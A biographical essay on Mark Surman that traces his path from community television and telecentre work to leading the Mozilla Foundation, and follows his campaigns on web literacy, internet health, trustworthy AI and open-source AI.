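# Mark Surman: from community technologist to president of Mozilla

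## Early career: community media, telecentres and open philanthropy, to 2008

Mark Surman, a Canadian technologist and activist from Toronto, became executive director of the Mozilla Foundation in 2008 and its president in 2022. He came to Mozilla from community media rather than software. Before 2008 he trained activists to make documentaries, worked in public-access television, helped nonprofits get online and directed an international programme for public computer centres. In his mid-twenties he also wrote two long essays on who should control communications networks.

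Mozilla is a group of organisations headed by a charity, the Mozilla Foundation, which dates from 2003 and makes grants. A taxable company, the Mozilla Corporation, makes the Firefox web browser. Most of its income has come from search companies, above all Google, which pay for a place in the browser. The Foundation owned the company for most of Mozilla's history, and Mozilla.org, also a nonprofit, owns it under the structure that took full effect in June 2026, so the company has no outside shareholders to pay. Firefox is open-source software, so anyone may read, change and share its code. When Surman arrived, the Foundation's stated belief was that the internet is a public resource and must stay open to all, according to the summary in IT News Africa's *Mark Surman appointed as Executive Director of Mozilla Foundation*.

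### Community television and the electronic commons

Surman's first real job, in the early 1990s, was teaching social activists to make their own documentaries, according to Seneca College's *Mark Surman*, a 2008 "About Me" profile. In *Introduction*, a message to the Nettime mailing list, Surman (1996) wrote that he had worked in both commercial television and public-access television, which lets members of the public show their own programmes on a cable channel.

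Surman drew on that world in his April 1994 essay *From VTR to Cyberspace*, where he considered how to keep a public space open on networks that private companies own. (A VTR is a video tape recorder; portable ones had made amateur television possible.) He called such a space an electronic commons, a part of the network where everyone can speak as well as listen. North Americans had already tried two ways of building one on cable, and he thought both had gone wrong.

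Surman named the American approach after Thomas Jefferson. Anyone could book time on the channel for free, first come, first served, and could say anything that was not commercial, libellous or obscene. From 1972 the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, required cable operators in the 100 largest markets to provide such channels. The mandate ended in 1979, but the number of open channels kept growing through the 1980s. Advocates expected them to revive the town meeting. Some Canadian channels tried the same policy, including one in Calgary, where Wendy O'Flaherty was programming manager. Surman wrote that the people who turned up there included the Ku Klux Klan, right-wing evangelists and the Aquarium Club, while groups working for social change hardly came. He concluded that a free channel does not remove the obstacles that keep people away. They may not know how to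 make television, their volunteers burn out, and people on the margins of society often have an uneasy relationship with its institutions.

After a year O'Flaherty ended the open-door policy and reserved the channel for disadvantaged groups and people with alternative material. Canadian channels generally did the same. Surman connected this policy with the ideas of the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci. Gramsci held that dominant groups keep power largely through culture, by making the existing order look natural, so their opponents need a culture of their own. The Canadian model for this approach was Challenge for Change, a National Film Board programme that gave cameras to activists and marginalised communities from 1966 to 1975.

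Limited access failed more slowly. Cable company employees decided who counted as alternative. The early staff were mostly activists, but many left, and those who stayed grew wary of offending their employer. Graduates of broadcasting colleges replaced them and brought a broadcaster's idea of quality. A group that wanted to borrow a portable camera might first have to spend a year and a half learning studio equipment. From 1986 the channels could sell sponsorship, so controversy could lose them money. Some staff turned away programmes about feminism or peace, saying the subjects were not local. The company was never likely to give up control, because it was legally responsible for anything libellous or obscene that went out.

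Surman wanted to combine the two models, with guaranteed open access as the foundation and institutions added for people whom access alone does not bring in. Parts of his evidence are thin. Calgary is a single channel, known through a 1973 article by its own manager, and he gave no count to support his remark that conservatives and "ego-trippers" dominated many American channels. The Canadian half is stronger, because he could cite Frank Spiller, who had helped design the national policy on community channels and reported in 1982 that hands-on access for citizens had become the exception.

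By 1994, Surman thought the internet was doing the community channel's job better than the channel itself. It carried mostly text, but anyone could post at any time and no company employee chose what went out. Many people were still left out, though, and he quoted the critic Mark Dery on how few women and people of colour were online and how much access cost. Activists were addressing the cost with FreeNets, local computer networks that offered free dial-up access and public terminals in libraries and community centres. For people who would not walk up to a library terminal, Surman pointed to Playing to Win, a computer centre in Harlem that 500 residents used each week and where they learned together rather than alone at home. A decade later he was running a programme for centres like it.

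In August 1994 Surman took the argument to Ottawa as the first keynote speaker at the Canadian Community Networks Conference. Bourque, in *Mark Surman pleads for "no gatekeepers"*, reported that he wanted an electronic commons with two-way communication built in, and "electronic parks" alongside the new commercial infrastructure. He told the delegates that people had a right to communicate and that they should press that view on every regulator who would listen. The headline's slogan fits poorly with what happened in Calgary, where the lack of a gatekeeper had given the Klan a television slot but had not brought in the activists. It makes sense only as half of the position in the essay, which also called for institutions built on that foundation.

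### The case against technological utopianism

In the second essay, *Wired Words* (May 1995), Surman compared the hopes that North Americans had for cable television between 1968 and 1974 with their hopes for the "information highway" between 1992 and 1995. The highway was a broadband network that cable and telephone companies were promising to build for films on demand, home shopping and many other services. Surman criticised three beliefs: that a new communications technology will bring great and beneficial social change, that the hardware's technical properties will cause the change, and that nothing on this scale has happened for centuries.

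Surman found the same language in the 1970s and the early 1990s. In 1970 the journalist Ralph Lee Smith, writing in *The Nation*, called for a national "electronic highway system" of cable, modelled on the interstate roads. A quarter of a century later, a writer in the *New York Times Magazine* described 1990 as a time before the term "information highway" existed. In the 1970s, 30 or 40 channels were supposed to cure television of its blandness, and by the early 1990s the number had risen to 500. The Canadian cable owner Ted Rogers said in 1972 that two-way services were two or three years off, and a White House office forecast that they would earn over $19 billion a year by 1989. In 1993 *Time* reported that video phones and smart televisions were only months away.

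Two-way cable is the most instructive of these cases because the technology worked. Trial systems were running in small American cities by the early 1970s. The operators lost interest when they saw that two-way service would cost more and earn less than they had predicted, while one-way television made money more easily. They also disliked that the people who wanted two-way service wanted regulators to treat cable firms as common carriers, obliged to sell capacity to anyone who asked. Surman expected the same thing to happen again. Videotron, a Quebec cable company, was building a system called UBI ("universal, bidirectional, interactive"), which would give subscribers enough outgoing capacity to send a credit card number or order a pizza, but not enough to publish anything.

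That is why he distrusted the utopians. He agreed that electric media had changed society, in a long revolution that was more than a century old and far from finished. But he thought that leaving social change to a technology meant, in practice, leaving it to whoever controlled the technology. He saw this attitude most plainly in *Wired* magazine, where some writers treated government and class conflict as if computers had made them obsolete. His counter-example was the campaigners for public-access channels, who achieved modest but real results by demanding channels and making the cable companies pay for them, rather than waiting for cable to deliver democracy.

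Surman thought the internet might break the pattern because it already existed. Reformers in the 1970s had argued for a kind of medium that very few people had used. By 1995 hundreds of thousands were online, publishing and arguing, and they could compare that experience with whatever the cable and telephone companies offered them. But he heavily qualified this hope. He quoted Mitch Kapor, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, who attributed the network's openness to the values of the researchers who built it. Now Microsoft, Sprint and the cable company TCI were building it, and their aims had little to do with democracy. Most people might still come online through a company's closed service.

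Surman ended with four recommendations. People should make it known that the new technology had done nothing for billions of others. They should take political action, in boardrooms as well as parliaments, to keep networks open. They should keep building systems for communication as well as commerce. Most important to him, they should learn the history, so that the public would be better informed when the next round of promises came.

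The essay's historical method has a weakness. Surman chose quotations because they resembled each other, many of them from magazines and speeches, and set them side by side. This shows that the same language returned, but it cannot show that the utopians' faith affected how cable turned out. His own account of the operators' finances suggests that more sober advocates would have ended up with much the same television.

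Accounts of Surman's life date his University of Toronto degree, in the history of community media, to either 1994 or 1996. The account that gives 1996 describes *Wired Words* as his undergraduate thesis. If it was, 1994 is too early for the degree. The essay's date would also fit a degree in 1995, so 1996 is more likely but not certain.

### Web Networks, the Commons Group and *Commonspace*

By January 1996 Surman had a full-time job developing content and publications at Web Networks in Toronto. In *Mark Surman -Web Networks-*, a directory entry from his time there, he described it as a nonprofit that sold internet services to Canadian groups working for social change: dial-up access in more than 20 cities, websites, training and online discussion. Web Networks was the Canadian member of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a coalition of activist computer networks that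 reached over 20 countries by 1994. Surman had praised APC in *From VTR to Cyberspace* as a safe and comfortable place for activists to communicate.

APC had grown up before the web, when it was hard to link activists across borders. Brian Murphy, in an account of those years, recalled "human gateways", people who copied messages by hand from one network and pasted them into another, and technicians who travelled the world to install software. The web took away much of APC's advantage. In APC's annual report for 2000, Surman described how commercial providers quickly undercut the members' prices and internet access became a cheap generic service. The members turned to training, websites and publishing tools instead. Surman had worried in 1995 about companies closing off the network, but APC's members were hurt by companies selling open access for less.

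One of the new tools was ActionApps, free software that let groups without technical staff update their websites and share material with other groups' sites. Surman led its development, according to the author's note to the same article. The article's only testimony to the software's value comes from APC's own projects manager, so it is unclear how many groups adopted it. According to the note, Surman also built rabble.ca, a left-leaning Canadian news site, and spent time "running" Web Networks. The Seneca College profile lists a narrower title for him at Web Networks, director of content and community.

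In 1998 he and Tonya Surman founded the Commons Group, a consultancy that drew up business and technical plans for online communities and operated until 2007. The firm has since described itself as "a leading source of advice and insight" on networks and social change, a claim no one outside the firm has endorsed. It also promoted social enterprise, which means running a business for a social purpose, among community technology groups.

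Surman wrote *Commonspace: Beyond Virtual Community* with Darren Wershler-Henry. Some accounts date the book to 2005, but it must have been published in 2001, because the author's note to an article in APC's report for 2000 calls it "recently released" and the article draws on interviews from 2001. The 2008 profile describes it as a book about web 2.0 "written before there was web 2.0". The term was a later name for sites whose users supply the content.

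### Telecentre.org

From 2005 to 2008 Surman directed telecentre.org, a programme supporting telecentres, which are public places where people without their own equipment can use computers and the internet and learn how they work. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) housed the programme and funded it with the Swiss Agency for Development and Cooperation and Microsoft. Ten years earlier Surman had listed Microsoft among the corporate giants whose plans for the internet worried him. He has put the size of the effort at $26 million, according to the 2008 profile.

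The programme gave money and services to networks of existing telecentres, usually national ones, rather than opening centres or paying their running costs. The networks then gave telecentre managers training and other practical help. The programme also connected the networks internationally through events and websites. Surman (2006) described one such event, the India Telecentre Forum in Delhi, where visitors from Mali, Hungary, Ecuador, Laos and several other countries toured Indian telecentres and compared them with their own. One visitor had just taken over the European Union of Telecottage Associations and was new to telecentres. The programme was based on the assumption that a manager with a difficult centre could learn more from other managers than from a donor, and that the networks would continue after the grants ended.

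Outside evaluators reviewed the programme, though IDRC commissioned and supported their work. Batchelor and Pena-Lopez (2010), in *Telecentre.org external program review*, examined the programme's work in Mali, Bangladesh and Colombia and made 20 recommendations for repeating it elsewhere. They judged that the programme had achieved its immediate aim of developing and strengthening a global community of people and organisations committed to telecentres. This finding concerns the people who run and support the centres, not whether visitors learned or earned more as a result.

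The network outlasted its first grant and its first director. In 2010 telecentre.org moved to a new host in the Philippines for a second five years. The National Computer Center's *Planning for telecentre.org 2.0* (2010) called it the principal ecosystem for telecentres around the world, but praise is to be expected from the Philippine agency that planned the move and was about to take over the programme.

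### Open philanthropy at the Shuttleworth Foundation

In July 2007 Surman began part-time work as a fellow of the Shuttleworth Foundation in Cape Town. Its founder, the South African entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth, had also started Ubuntu, a popular free operating system built on Linux, and Canonical, the company behind it. Surman's subject was what he called open philanthropy: running a charitable funder by open-source methods, with its plans, work and results shared. (The American funder once named Open Philanthropy has no connection with it.)

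After a first visit, Surman posted his to-do list, originally written for the foundation's internal wiki. He planned to write up the foundation's existing open practices, such as the wiki itself and the Creative Commons licence in its standard grant agreement, which lets others reuse the work it funds. He had just failed to record a good meeting, and wanted to buy pocket recorders so that the foundation could publish its meetings as podcasts. He also planned a "theory of change", a statement of what the foundation hoped to achieve and how, which he and a colleague would turn into a public manifesto.

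The ambitious item on Surman's list was "one big experiment", a proposal to apply what Canonical had learned from making Ubuntu to a social cause such as open education, the movement for teaching materials that anyone may use and adapt. He named community, release cycles, leadership and planning sprints as its four elements. Ubuntu comes out every six months on a fixed date. Contributors meet beforehand to agree on what they will attempt, and work that is not ready is held for the next release. Teachers writing lessons together could follow the same schedule, publishing a usable edition at each deadline rather than waiting for a perfect one. Surman suggested trying this on Kusasa, one of the foundation's education projects, or with a community of teachers around Thutong, South Africa's national education portal. There is no sign that the experiment took place.

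The Cape Town Open Education Declaration is a more concrete result. It grew out of a September 2007 meeting in the city held by the Shuttleworth Foundation and the Open Society Institute, another funder, and appeared the following January. The signatories urged teachers to create and share open materials, authors and publishers to release their work under open licences, and governments to open materials bought with public money to the public. Surman helped develop the text, but it was a collective work and his own share is hard to separate.

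Mozilla named Surman executive director in August 2008. Helen King, principal adviser at the foundation behind his fellowship, told IT News Africa that the move proved the fellowship programme was working, since it existed to let people explore new ideas and then take them to "places that matter". Judging the programme by the job a fellow gets does not show whether funders that work openly give money away better than those that do not. Surman said he would take the work he had begun in Cape Town with him to Mozilla, which he joined on 22 September.

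## Executive director of the Mozilla Foundation: a movement for the open web, 2008–2018

### The appointment

Mozilla took more than a year to find its new director. Frank Hecker, who had run the Foundation since 2006, first announced his departure in April 2007, according to *Mozilla Names Shuttleworth Fellow Executive Director* (Ryan, 2008). The Foundation then had $35 million in assets. The qualifications in its *Executive Position Specification* (2007) included ten years in senior management and a willingness to resolve issues "in a fishbowl".

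Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's chair, wrote that the executive director should expand the Foundation's reach by finding new ways to strengthen the open web, a public system built on shared standards where anyone can publish without permission (Baker, 2007). She did not want the director to decide product questions, so the role was broad but included little say over Firefox.

In June 2008, while still a Shuttleworth fellow, Surman published a blog post about what the Foundation might become. The Mozilla Corporation and Mozilla Messaging, the company that developed the email program Thunderbird, had their own leadership and money. The Foundation supported a handful of smaller software projects and gave a few grants for open source and web accessibility. Surman wanted it to build a popular movement as well. Baker replied under the post that new activities less directly tied to the products "would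 be a great role for the Foundation".

A month later Baker introduced him to Mozilla's contributors as the person the board and search committee wanted. She presented no other candidate. Contributors could question him in a live broadcast on 23 July and send her their views afterwards. Baker announced the appointment on 18 August. In a post quoted in InternetNews' *Mozilla grabs new Exec Director from Shuttleworth* (2008), Surman wrote that no job could be more exciting for someone "obsessed with reinventing how foundations work".

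### Why a browser was not enough

Surman's June post drew on the release of Firefox 3 that week. Over 8 million people downloaded it in a day, and 1.6 million had pledged to do so. He took the pledges as a sign that people cared about keeping the web open, but those without technical skills had very little to do after downloading the browser. Surman thought the Foundation could ask Firefox's 170 million users to help define the open web, explain it to their families and eventually invent new parts of it. He hoped for a million more active contributors.

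Over the next five years he developed this into a fuller argument. A browser can follow open standards fully and still show its user only closed services. In 2011 Surman gave the example of an eleven-year-old who posted video game commentaries every day but could not take YouTube apart or change how it worked. In January 2013 he summarized his case in five lines, which Greg Wilson reprinted in *Why Web Literacy?* (2013). Surman wrote that people had looked under the hood of the early web, worked out how it functioned and made things, and that the web had produced great creativity and wealth. He said the hood had since become harder to open, and that Mozilla should make it easy again and help hundreds of millions of people become makers.

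In rough notes from 2009, Surman wrote about getting people to appreciate what they have before they lose it, which is the political half of the argument. Someone who has never made anything on the web may not notice when a company or a government removes the freedom to do so. If most users do not notice, a browser maker has few allies when it objects. Surman had reached a similar conclusion about Calgary's cable channel in 1994: access alone does not make people take part.

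Surman's argument is weakest where it assumes that people who learn to make things on the web will understand it and commit to defending it. A person can learn to build a web page and remain content with YouTube. Surman acknowledged that the case was hard to make, titling the 2013 post "I need help explaining 'why?'". A commenter on the 2008 post, who campaigned on Canadian copyright law, raised a different problem. In the commenter's experience, broad coalitions end up taking positions that a growing number of their members oppose. The commenter preferred that a software project's foundation concentrate on the software.

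### Drumbeat, the festival and the newsroom fellowships

Surman's first attempt at building a movement was Mozilla Drumbeat. In *Drumbeat notes #1*, he described the plan in 2009: millions of people would become "stewards of the open web". They would meet at hundreds of small local events, many of them already running, and discuss problems online. A larger annual event would address one issue, such as security or identity, and publish proposals.

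The concept was hard to define. In slides from July 2010, Mozilla (2010) listed more than a dozen causes under "open web", from net neutrality to accessibility and open government. Eaves, a supporter whose post had prompted Surman's in 2008, called Drumbeat a great starting point but hoped it would become easier to join in. By the end of 2010 Surman was concentrating on particular professions. He told Creative Commons, in *Mark Surman from the Mozilla Foundation*, that he spent most of his effort reaching people outside software, such as filmmakers, scientists, journalists and teachers. In 2011 he judged that Drumbeat's biggest achievement had been a new way of working with these "web makers", which was a real result but a much smaller one than millions of stewards.

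The annual event survived as the Mozilla Festival, which began in 2010. Participants were supposed to set much of the programme themselves after they arrived, and to build things rather than listen to talks. *Lessons from #Mozfest* (Usher and Lewis, 2011) describes that year's festival in London, where journalists and programmers wrote the first version of a data journalism handbook together. The two academics also found plenty of people who wanted to talk, and proposed a panel themselves. A later festival invited people from more than 40 countries, according to Creative Bloq. The festival outlasted both Drumbeat and the teaching programmes that followed.

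At the 2011 festival Mozilla introduced its first newsroom fellows. Its $3 million programme with the Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism, placed programmers in news organisations for a year to write software. The partners planned to appoint 15 fellows over three years, according to the Online News Association's *Media, Freedom, and the Web* (2011). Design challenges for the first five places drew more than 285 entries. Sixty entrants then took a month-long online course, and 20 finalists spent a week building prototypes in Berlin. The winners went to Al Jazeera, the BBC, the *Boston Globe*, the *Guardian* and Zeit Online.

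Surman told Usher and Lewis that Mozilla wanted to influence the web by working with the people who make things on it. He said nobody he worked with saw the traditional newsroom as the most important part of that effort. All five fellows nevertheless went to large, established organisations. Surman explained that Mozilla had looked for newsrooms that were already comfortable on the web. Michael Maness of Knight thought that older news organisations needed support as much as start-ups did.

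In March 2012 the partners renamed the programme OpenNews, offered eight fellowships and added the *New York Times* as a host, as The Next Web (2012) reported. Aron Pilhofer, an editor there, welcomed the chance to "dig deep", which newsrooms could rarely do. OpenNews later paused the fellowships to re-evaluate them, according to Nieman Lab. Usher and Lewis wrote before the first fellows started work, so their report is good evidence of the programme's aims and selection but not of any effect on journalism.

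### Teaching the web, 2011–2017

In 2011 Surman asked Mozilla's community whether it should "go big in learning". He proposed a worldwide institution in which people would teach one another by building things, with a laboratory for experiments and a system for certifying skills. He argued that schools mostly taught office software and warned children about cyberbullying, while adults could train for certificates from companies such as Cisco. Few people taught the web itself. Even the open education movement, which he had worked with in Cape Town, often just put recorded lectures online.

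Most of the replies were enthusiastic, though several came from people already working with Mozilla. One dissenter, who wrote "I don't want a world of Mozillians," wanted Mozilla to lead the defence of the open web and supply tools, as Creative Commons supplied licences, and then leave people to learn in their own places.

Open Badges came closest to that model. A badge is an online record of a skill, and Mozilla built shared software that other organisations could use to issue their own. Belshaw recalled in *Today is my last day at Mozilla* that Mozilla began the project with Peer 2 Peer University, which organises free online study groups, and tied it to a digital-learning programme at the MacArthur Foundation. In 2017 IMS Global, a standards body for educational technology, took over the badge specification. MacArthur also partnered with Mozilla on Hive, a set of local networks of youth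 programmes, schools and cultural institutions that worked together on digital learning.

Webmaker, which Mozilla launched in May 2012, was the centre of the effort. Its partners included Tumblr, SoundCloud, the San Francisco Public Library and the London Zoo, according to eWeek's *Mozilla Webmaker Aims to Turn Web Users Into Coders*. Two early tools were Thimble, for writing web pages, and Popcorn, for combining video with other web material. Both were based on Surman's idea that people learn how the web works by making and sharing things on it. Staff also drew up a Web Literacy Map, which divided web literacy into competencies, and those into skills. The skills under privacy, for instance, included taking steps to secure an unencrypted connection.

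Maker Party took the same approach offline, with a season of events where volunteers taught others. Surman called it a "global lab" for testing the ideas behind Webmaker.

In April 2014, Brendan Eich resigned after ten days as chief executive of the Mozilla Corporation, following a backlash over his 2008 donation to a campaign against same-sex marriage (eWeek, *Brendan Eich's Departure Will Mar Mozilla but Not Stop Its Innovation*, 2014). Surman wrote publicly that Mozilla had not fired Eich, and that Eich could have kept both his opinion and his job if he had shown empathy to the people his opinion hurt.

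In late 2017, Mozilla announced that it would end its local teaching work. Hive, the Mozilla Clubs and the grassroots literacy programmes would close over the following year, and some of their staff would leave. In *Mozilla Learning Updates, Transitions and Sunsets*, Chris Lawrence, the departing head of the programme, wrote that the work had begun when the internet looked like a path to wider participation, but that surveillance and propaganda had since come to dominate the story. He said Mozilla now needed to put its money and its public voice into "a more immediate and bigger set of fights". Mozilla would continue some literacy work through fellowships, research and curriculum.

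This explanation is hard to reconcile with the original argument for the teaching programme. If an informed public protects the web, growing threats are a reason to teach more people. The best answer is that a teaching programme may need a generation to change public opinion, while companies and legislators make lasting decisions within a year or two. Lawrence credited the teaching with "real change" in how educators understood and used technology. But he gave no count of learners or measure of what they had learned, so his account does not show how close Mozilla came to its goal of reaching hundreds of millions of people.

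### Internet health

By then Surman had changed the Foundation's main goal. In February 2016 he wrote that Mozilla wanted to make the health of the internet a mainstream issue, like the environment. In the 1950s, he argued, only scientists and a few outdoor enthusiasts worried about clean air and water. After decades of campaigning, governments regulated polluters and ordinary people recycled. He thought the internet was still at a stage similar to the environment in the 1950s, with censorship and surveillance spreading while most users saw only a "thing" that other things connect to.

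Mozilla tried the message on billboards reading "Food. Water. Shelter. Internet." in San Francisco, Washington and New York. It also worked with the Electronic Frontier Foundation to support Let's Encrypt, which makes it easier for websites to encrypt their traffic. It worked with the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* on better online comments, and placed fellows at groups such as Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union.

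The environmental comparison explains why Surman expected slow progress, but it is imperfect. People who live beside a polluted river can usually see or smell the damage, whereas people often liked using the services that worried Surman and might not agree that anything was wrong.

Campaigners therefore needed a way to show the damage, and Mozilla tried to provide one with the Internet Health Report. Surman launched a prototype in January 2017 and invited readers to comment in the margins and contribute research. MIT Technology Review's *The Internet Is Sick* reported that its evidence included the dominance of companies such as Google and 56 government shutdowns of the internet in 2016. Surman told the magazine that the internet had promoted democracy and entrepreneurship but "risks becoming the opposite of that". In his launch post, Mozilla's *Digital Citizens, Let's Talk About Internet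 Health*, he recalled the internet of the mid-1990s as "a commons that belonged to everyone". His own writing from that period was more critical and discussed how many people were left out.

Other projects dealt with particular products. In *Privacy Not Included*, a buyer's guide, Mozilla told shoppers which internet-connected gadgets it considered secure and trustworthy. It also campaigned for Amazon and YouTube to change their products in the public interest, and later asked YouTube users to report strange recommendations. These projects required much less of people than Webmaker had, since a shopper can avoid an insecure doorbell camera without understanding how it works. That makes the method easier to spread, but it treats people as consumers, the role that Surman had wanted in 2008 to help them leave.

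Common Voice was closer to his original idea, because people who cannot program can contribute to it. Volunteers record themselves speaking, and Mozilla publishes the recordings for anyone building speech software. Mozilla lists it among the projects the Foundation launched under Surman and describes it as the world's largest open-source collection of its kind.

The growth of the wider movement is also hard to establish. In a biography from the internet-health years, Surman said he led a community of more than 10,000 active Mozillians. That is far fewer than the extra million he had hoped for, even if Mozilla counted contributors narrowly.

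The Mozilla Manifesto, the 2007 statement of principles, also came to reflect this change of outlook. Its ten original principles concern matters such as access, privacy, shared technical standards and open-source software. Surman has said that its description of the internet as a global public resource was one of the things that first drew him to Mozilla. The Pledge for a Healthy Internet, added later, is a commitment to an internet that includes all peoples, promotes civil discourse and human dignity, elevates reasoned argument and verifiable facts, and encourages diverse communities to work together.

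Accounts conflict on when the four commitments were added to the Manifesto. Surman, writing in Fortune (2026), dated the addition to December 2022, while the Mozilla (2007) page that carries the Manifesto gives 2017 as the year of writing. Mozilla introduced the commitments with the words "Today we add" in a post of 29 March 2018, two days before its twentieth anniversary. They therefore took effect that day and the 2022 date is wrong, though the text may well have existed in draft in 2017.

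The pledge goes further than the original principles because it covers how people treat each other online as well as whether they can get online. Openness and civil discourse can conflict, because an internet that anyone may use without permission will also carry propaganda and abuse. Mozilla committed itself to both without a rule for choosing between them.

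## The turn to trustworthy AI and the case for open-source AI, since 2018

Internet health covered so many problems that the Foundation concentrated on one theme at a time, which in 2018 was personal data. In the second half of that year, staff drafted five to ten possible goals to follow it and asked partners and people at the Mozilla Festival for feedback. The executive team chose "better machine decision making" and took it to the board on 15 November. Mozilla later renamed the goal "trustworthy AI".

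The recommendation to the board dates from November 2018, although Mozilla's own archive of the process dates the decision to 2019. Staff spent 2019 working out what the goal meant, and only afterwards interviewed experts and reviewed the research, so they chose the subject before studying it in depth. The Foundation committed about 60% of the resources for its movement-building programmes to the subject for several years.

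Mozilla explained its choice to focus on AI in a December 2020 post. In 1998, the growth of the web was shaping the direction of computing, so Mozilla built a browser and worked on web standards. Twenty years later, huge stores of data, algorithms and sensors were shaping it instead. This explains why AI mattered, but not how a charity known for a browser could hope to change it.

### *Creating Trustworthy AI*

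Surman and Rebecca Ricks, a Mozilla researcher, tried to answer that in a white paper, *Creating Trustworthy AI*. Mozilla invited comments on a draft in 2020 and published the final version that December. Mozilla defined AI broadly, from simple automation to complex machine learning, so a program that recommends videos counts as much as a chatbot does. The definition also included the people who maintain the systems.

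Surman and Ricks named harms that were already happening. A handful of companies had the resources to build AI, and they collected personal data invasively. Their systems often reproduced existing discrimination, and the companies revealed too little about how the systems worked for anyone to hold them responsible. The paper also covers the exploitation of workers and the environment, and attacks that use AI.

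To guard against these harms, they set two tests, agency and accountability. Agency means that people keep control of what a system does to them and their data. Accountability means that companies face real consequences when their systems cause harm. Surman used the same two words when Matsakis (2023), in *Mozilla's Mark Surman on what worries him about AI*, asked him to define trustworthy AI. Neither test has a threshold, so it is unclear whether a video site that gives viewers some agency through a "not interested" button gives them enough.

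The paper proposes four means of change: better norms among the people who build AI, new products, consumer demand for them, and stronger regulation. Mozilla drew this combination from the browser wars of the early 2000s, when regulators restrained Microsoft, open-source developers made Firefox, web developers adopted shared standards, and consumers switched. That history supports the view that no single method would have been enough. It is a weaker guide to whether the combination will work for AI, because training a competitive model costs far more than writing a browser did.

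### The study of YouTube's recommendations

Mozilla applied these ideas in a campaign about YouTube. In 2019 it published examples of harmful videos that YouTube had recommended, and then a running list of the times the company had dismissed the problem, according to a Mozilla timeline. Outsiders could not settle the argument because YouTube did not share its recommendation data.

Mozilla therefore asked viewers to supply the data. It released RegretsReporter, a Firefox and Chrome extension that let people report videos they regretted watching. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets*, 37,380 people in 190 countries installed it. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of them reported 3,362 videos. Mozilla and research assistants from the University of Exeter then compared the videos with YouTube's published rules. Misinformation, especially about COVID-19, was the most common violation they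 found, ahead of violent content, hate speech and scams.

Mozilla calculated that YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos volunteers reported regretting. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because recommendations also supply much of what people watch. It is better evidence that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. Some of that difference would exist even with a good recommendation system, because people who search usually know what they want.

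Mozilla also reported two findings that depend less on taste. In 43.6% of the cases where it knew what a volunteer had watched beforehand, the recommended video was unrelated. About 9% of the recommended videos that people regretted later disappeared from YouTube, after drawing 160 million views together. Several were removed for breaking YouTube's own rules, so the company had been promoting material it did not allow.

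Fewer than one in twenty of the people who installed the extension reported anything, and those who did were volunteers for a campaign against the system they were judging, so the study cannot show how often an ordinary viewer meets a harmful recommendation. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* is still a useful example of how far outsiders can hold a company accountable without its cooperation. Thousands of people could document what the system had recommended, but they could not find out why. In September 2022 Mozilla published a follow-up study on the other test, agency, examining how much control viewers had over their recommendations.

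### From accountability to open alternatives

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Surman began to focus more on building AI. In March 2023, he and Moez Draief announced in *Fortune* that Mozilla would start a company, Mozilla.ai, to help make trustworthy open-source AI (Surman 2023). They wanted the dominant companies to be part of the solution, "but only a small part".

That autumn he took up the question of whether governments should let developers publish powerful models. Before the British government's AI Safety Summit, he drafted an open letter with Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla and Camille François of Columbia University, according to *Openness as Antidote* (2026), an account by Columbia's Institute of Global Politics. The letter, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, has 1,821 signatures. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true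 of proprietary technology. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison", and wanted it to allow independent research into AI's harms, public scrutiny, and easier entry for new developers.

The signatories included the journalist Maria Ressa, the researcher Joy Buolamwini, Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. Meta and Mistral released open models and had a commercial interest in being free to do so. The signatories stated that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI, so their number is evidence of support for openness in general, not for publishing any particular model.

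A week after the summit, in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI*, Surman and François called for regulation and open markets as well as open source. They wanted rules that protect people and hold companies accountable for harm, and they criticised the summit for its interest in self-regulation. They also opposed licensing large language models, because licences might leave fewer organisations in control of the technology. They noted that Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and asked governments to enforce competition law early. They saw open source as the way for smaller developers to get the parts they need to compete, but wrote that it was no panacea and that companies could use it to consolidate their power.

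The change shows in *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* (February 2024), in which Surman, Bdeir and colleagues updated the 2020 paper and named openness, competition and accountability as their aims. Agency remained part of the definition, but openness and competition had become the conditions for accountability because, Mozilla argued, there is less independent research and scrutiny without them. In March, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, asked the White House and Congress to use "great caution" before regulating the publication of open models. The Foundation was now asking for stricter rules on what companies do with AI while opposing strict rules on releasing it.

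By June 2026 Surman had extended his case for open-source AI to countries. He wrote in *Fortune* that the most important questions were who controls the infrastructure behind AI and what values it protects. He cited the American government's suspension of access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. The suspension had alarmed governments and businesses elsewhere. He proposed a coalition of "middle powers" such as Canada and the European Union, which were making open source part of their national plans. Britain had announced a fund for open-source builders.

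Surman wrote that with open-source AI "anyone can look under the hood", an image he had used for the early web in 2013. In 2013 he wanted hundreds of millions of people to learn how to look for themselves, but in 2026 he thought it was enough that governments, companies and researchers could do so on everyone's behalf.

### The argument that openness makes AI safer

Surman argues that open-source AI is safer because outsiders can inspect published systems and use what they learn to hold developers to account, and because no small group controls AI when many organisations can supply it.

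The YouTube study shows why inspection matters, since Mozilla needed thousands of volunteers to get a partial view of a closed system. A published model is much easier to test, and researchers can examine its internal workings as well as its answers. But it differs from published software. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which Surman co-wrote, notes that access to ordinary source code helps people explain what a program does, while an AI system's behaviour depends jointly on its data, code, hardware and other parts.

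Inspection leads to accountability only if someone can act on the results. YouTube was able to dismiss criticism for years, and it could have done so even if its system had been open. Surman's call for regulation addresses this problem. But openness also makes it less clear who should answer for harm. A company that runs a closed model knows who its customers are, while strangers can change a published model and use it without the developer's knowledge.

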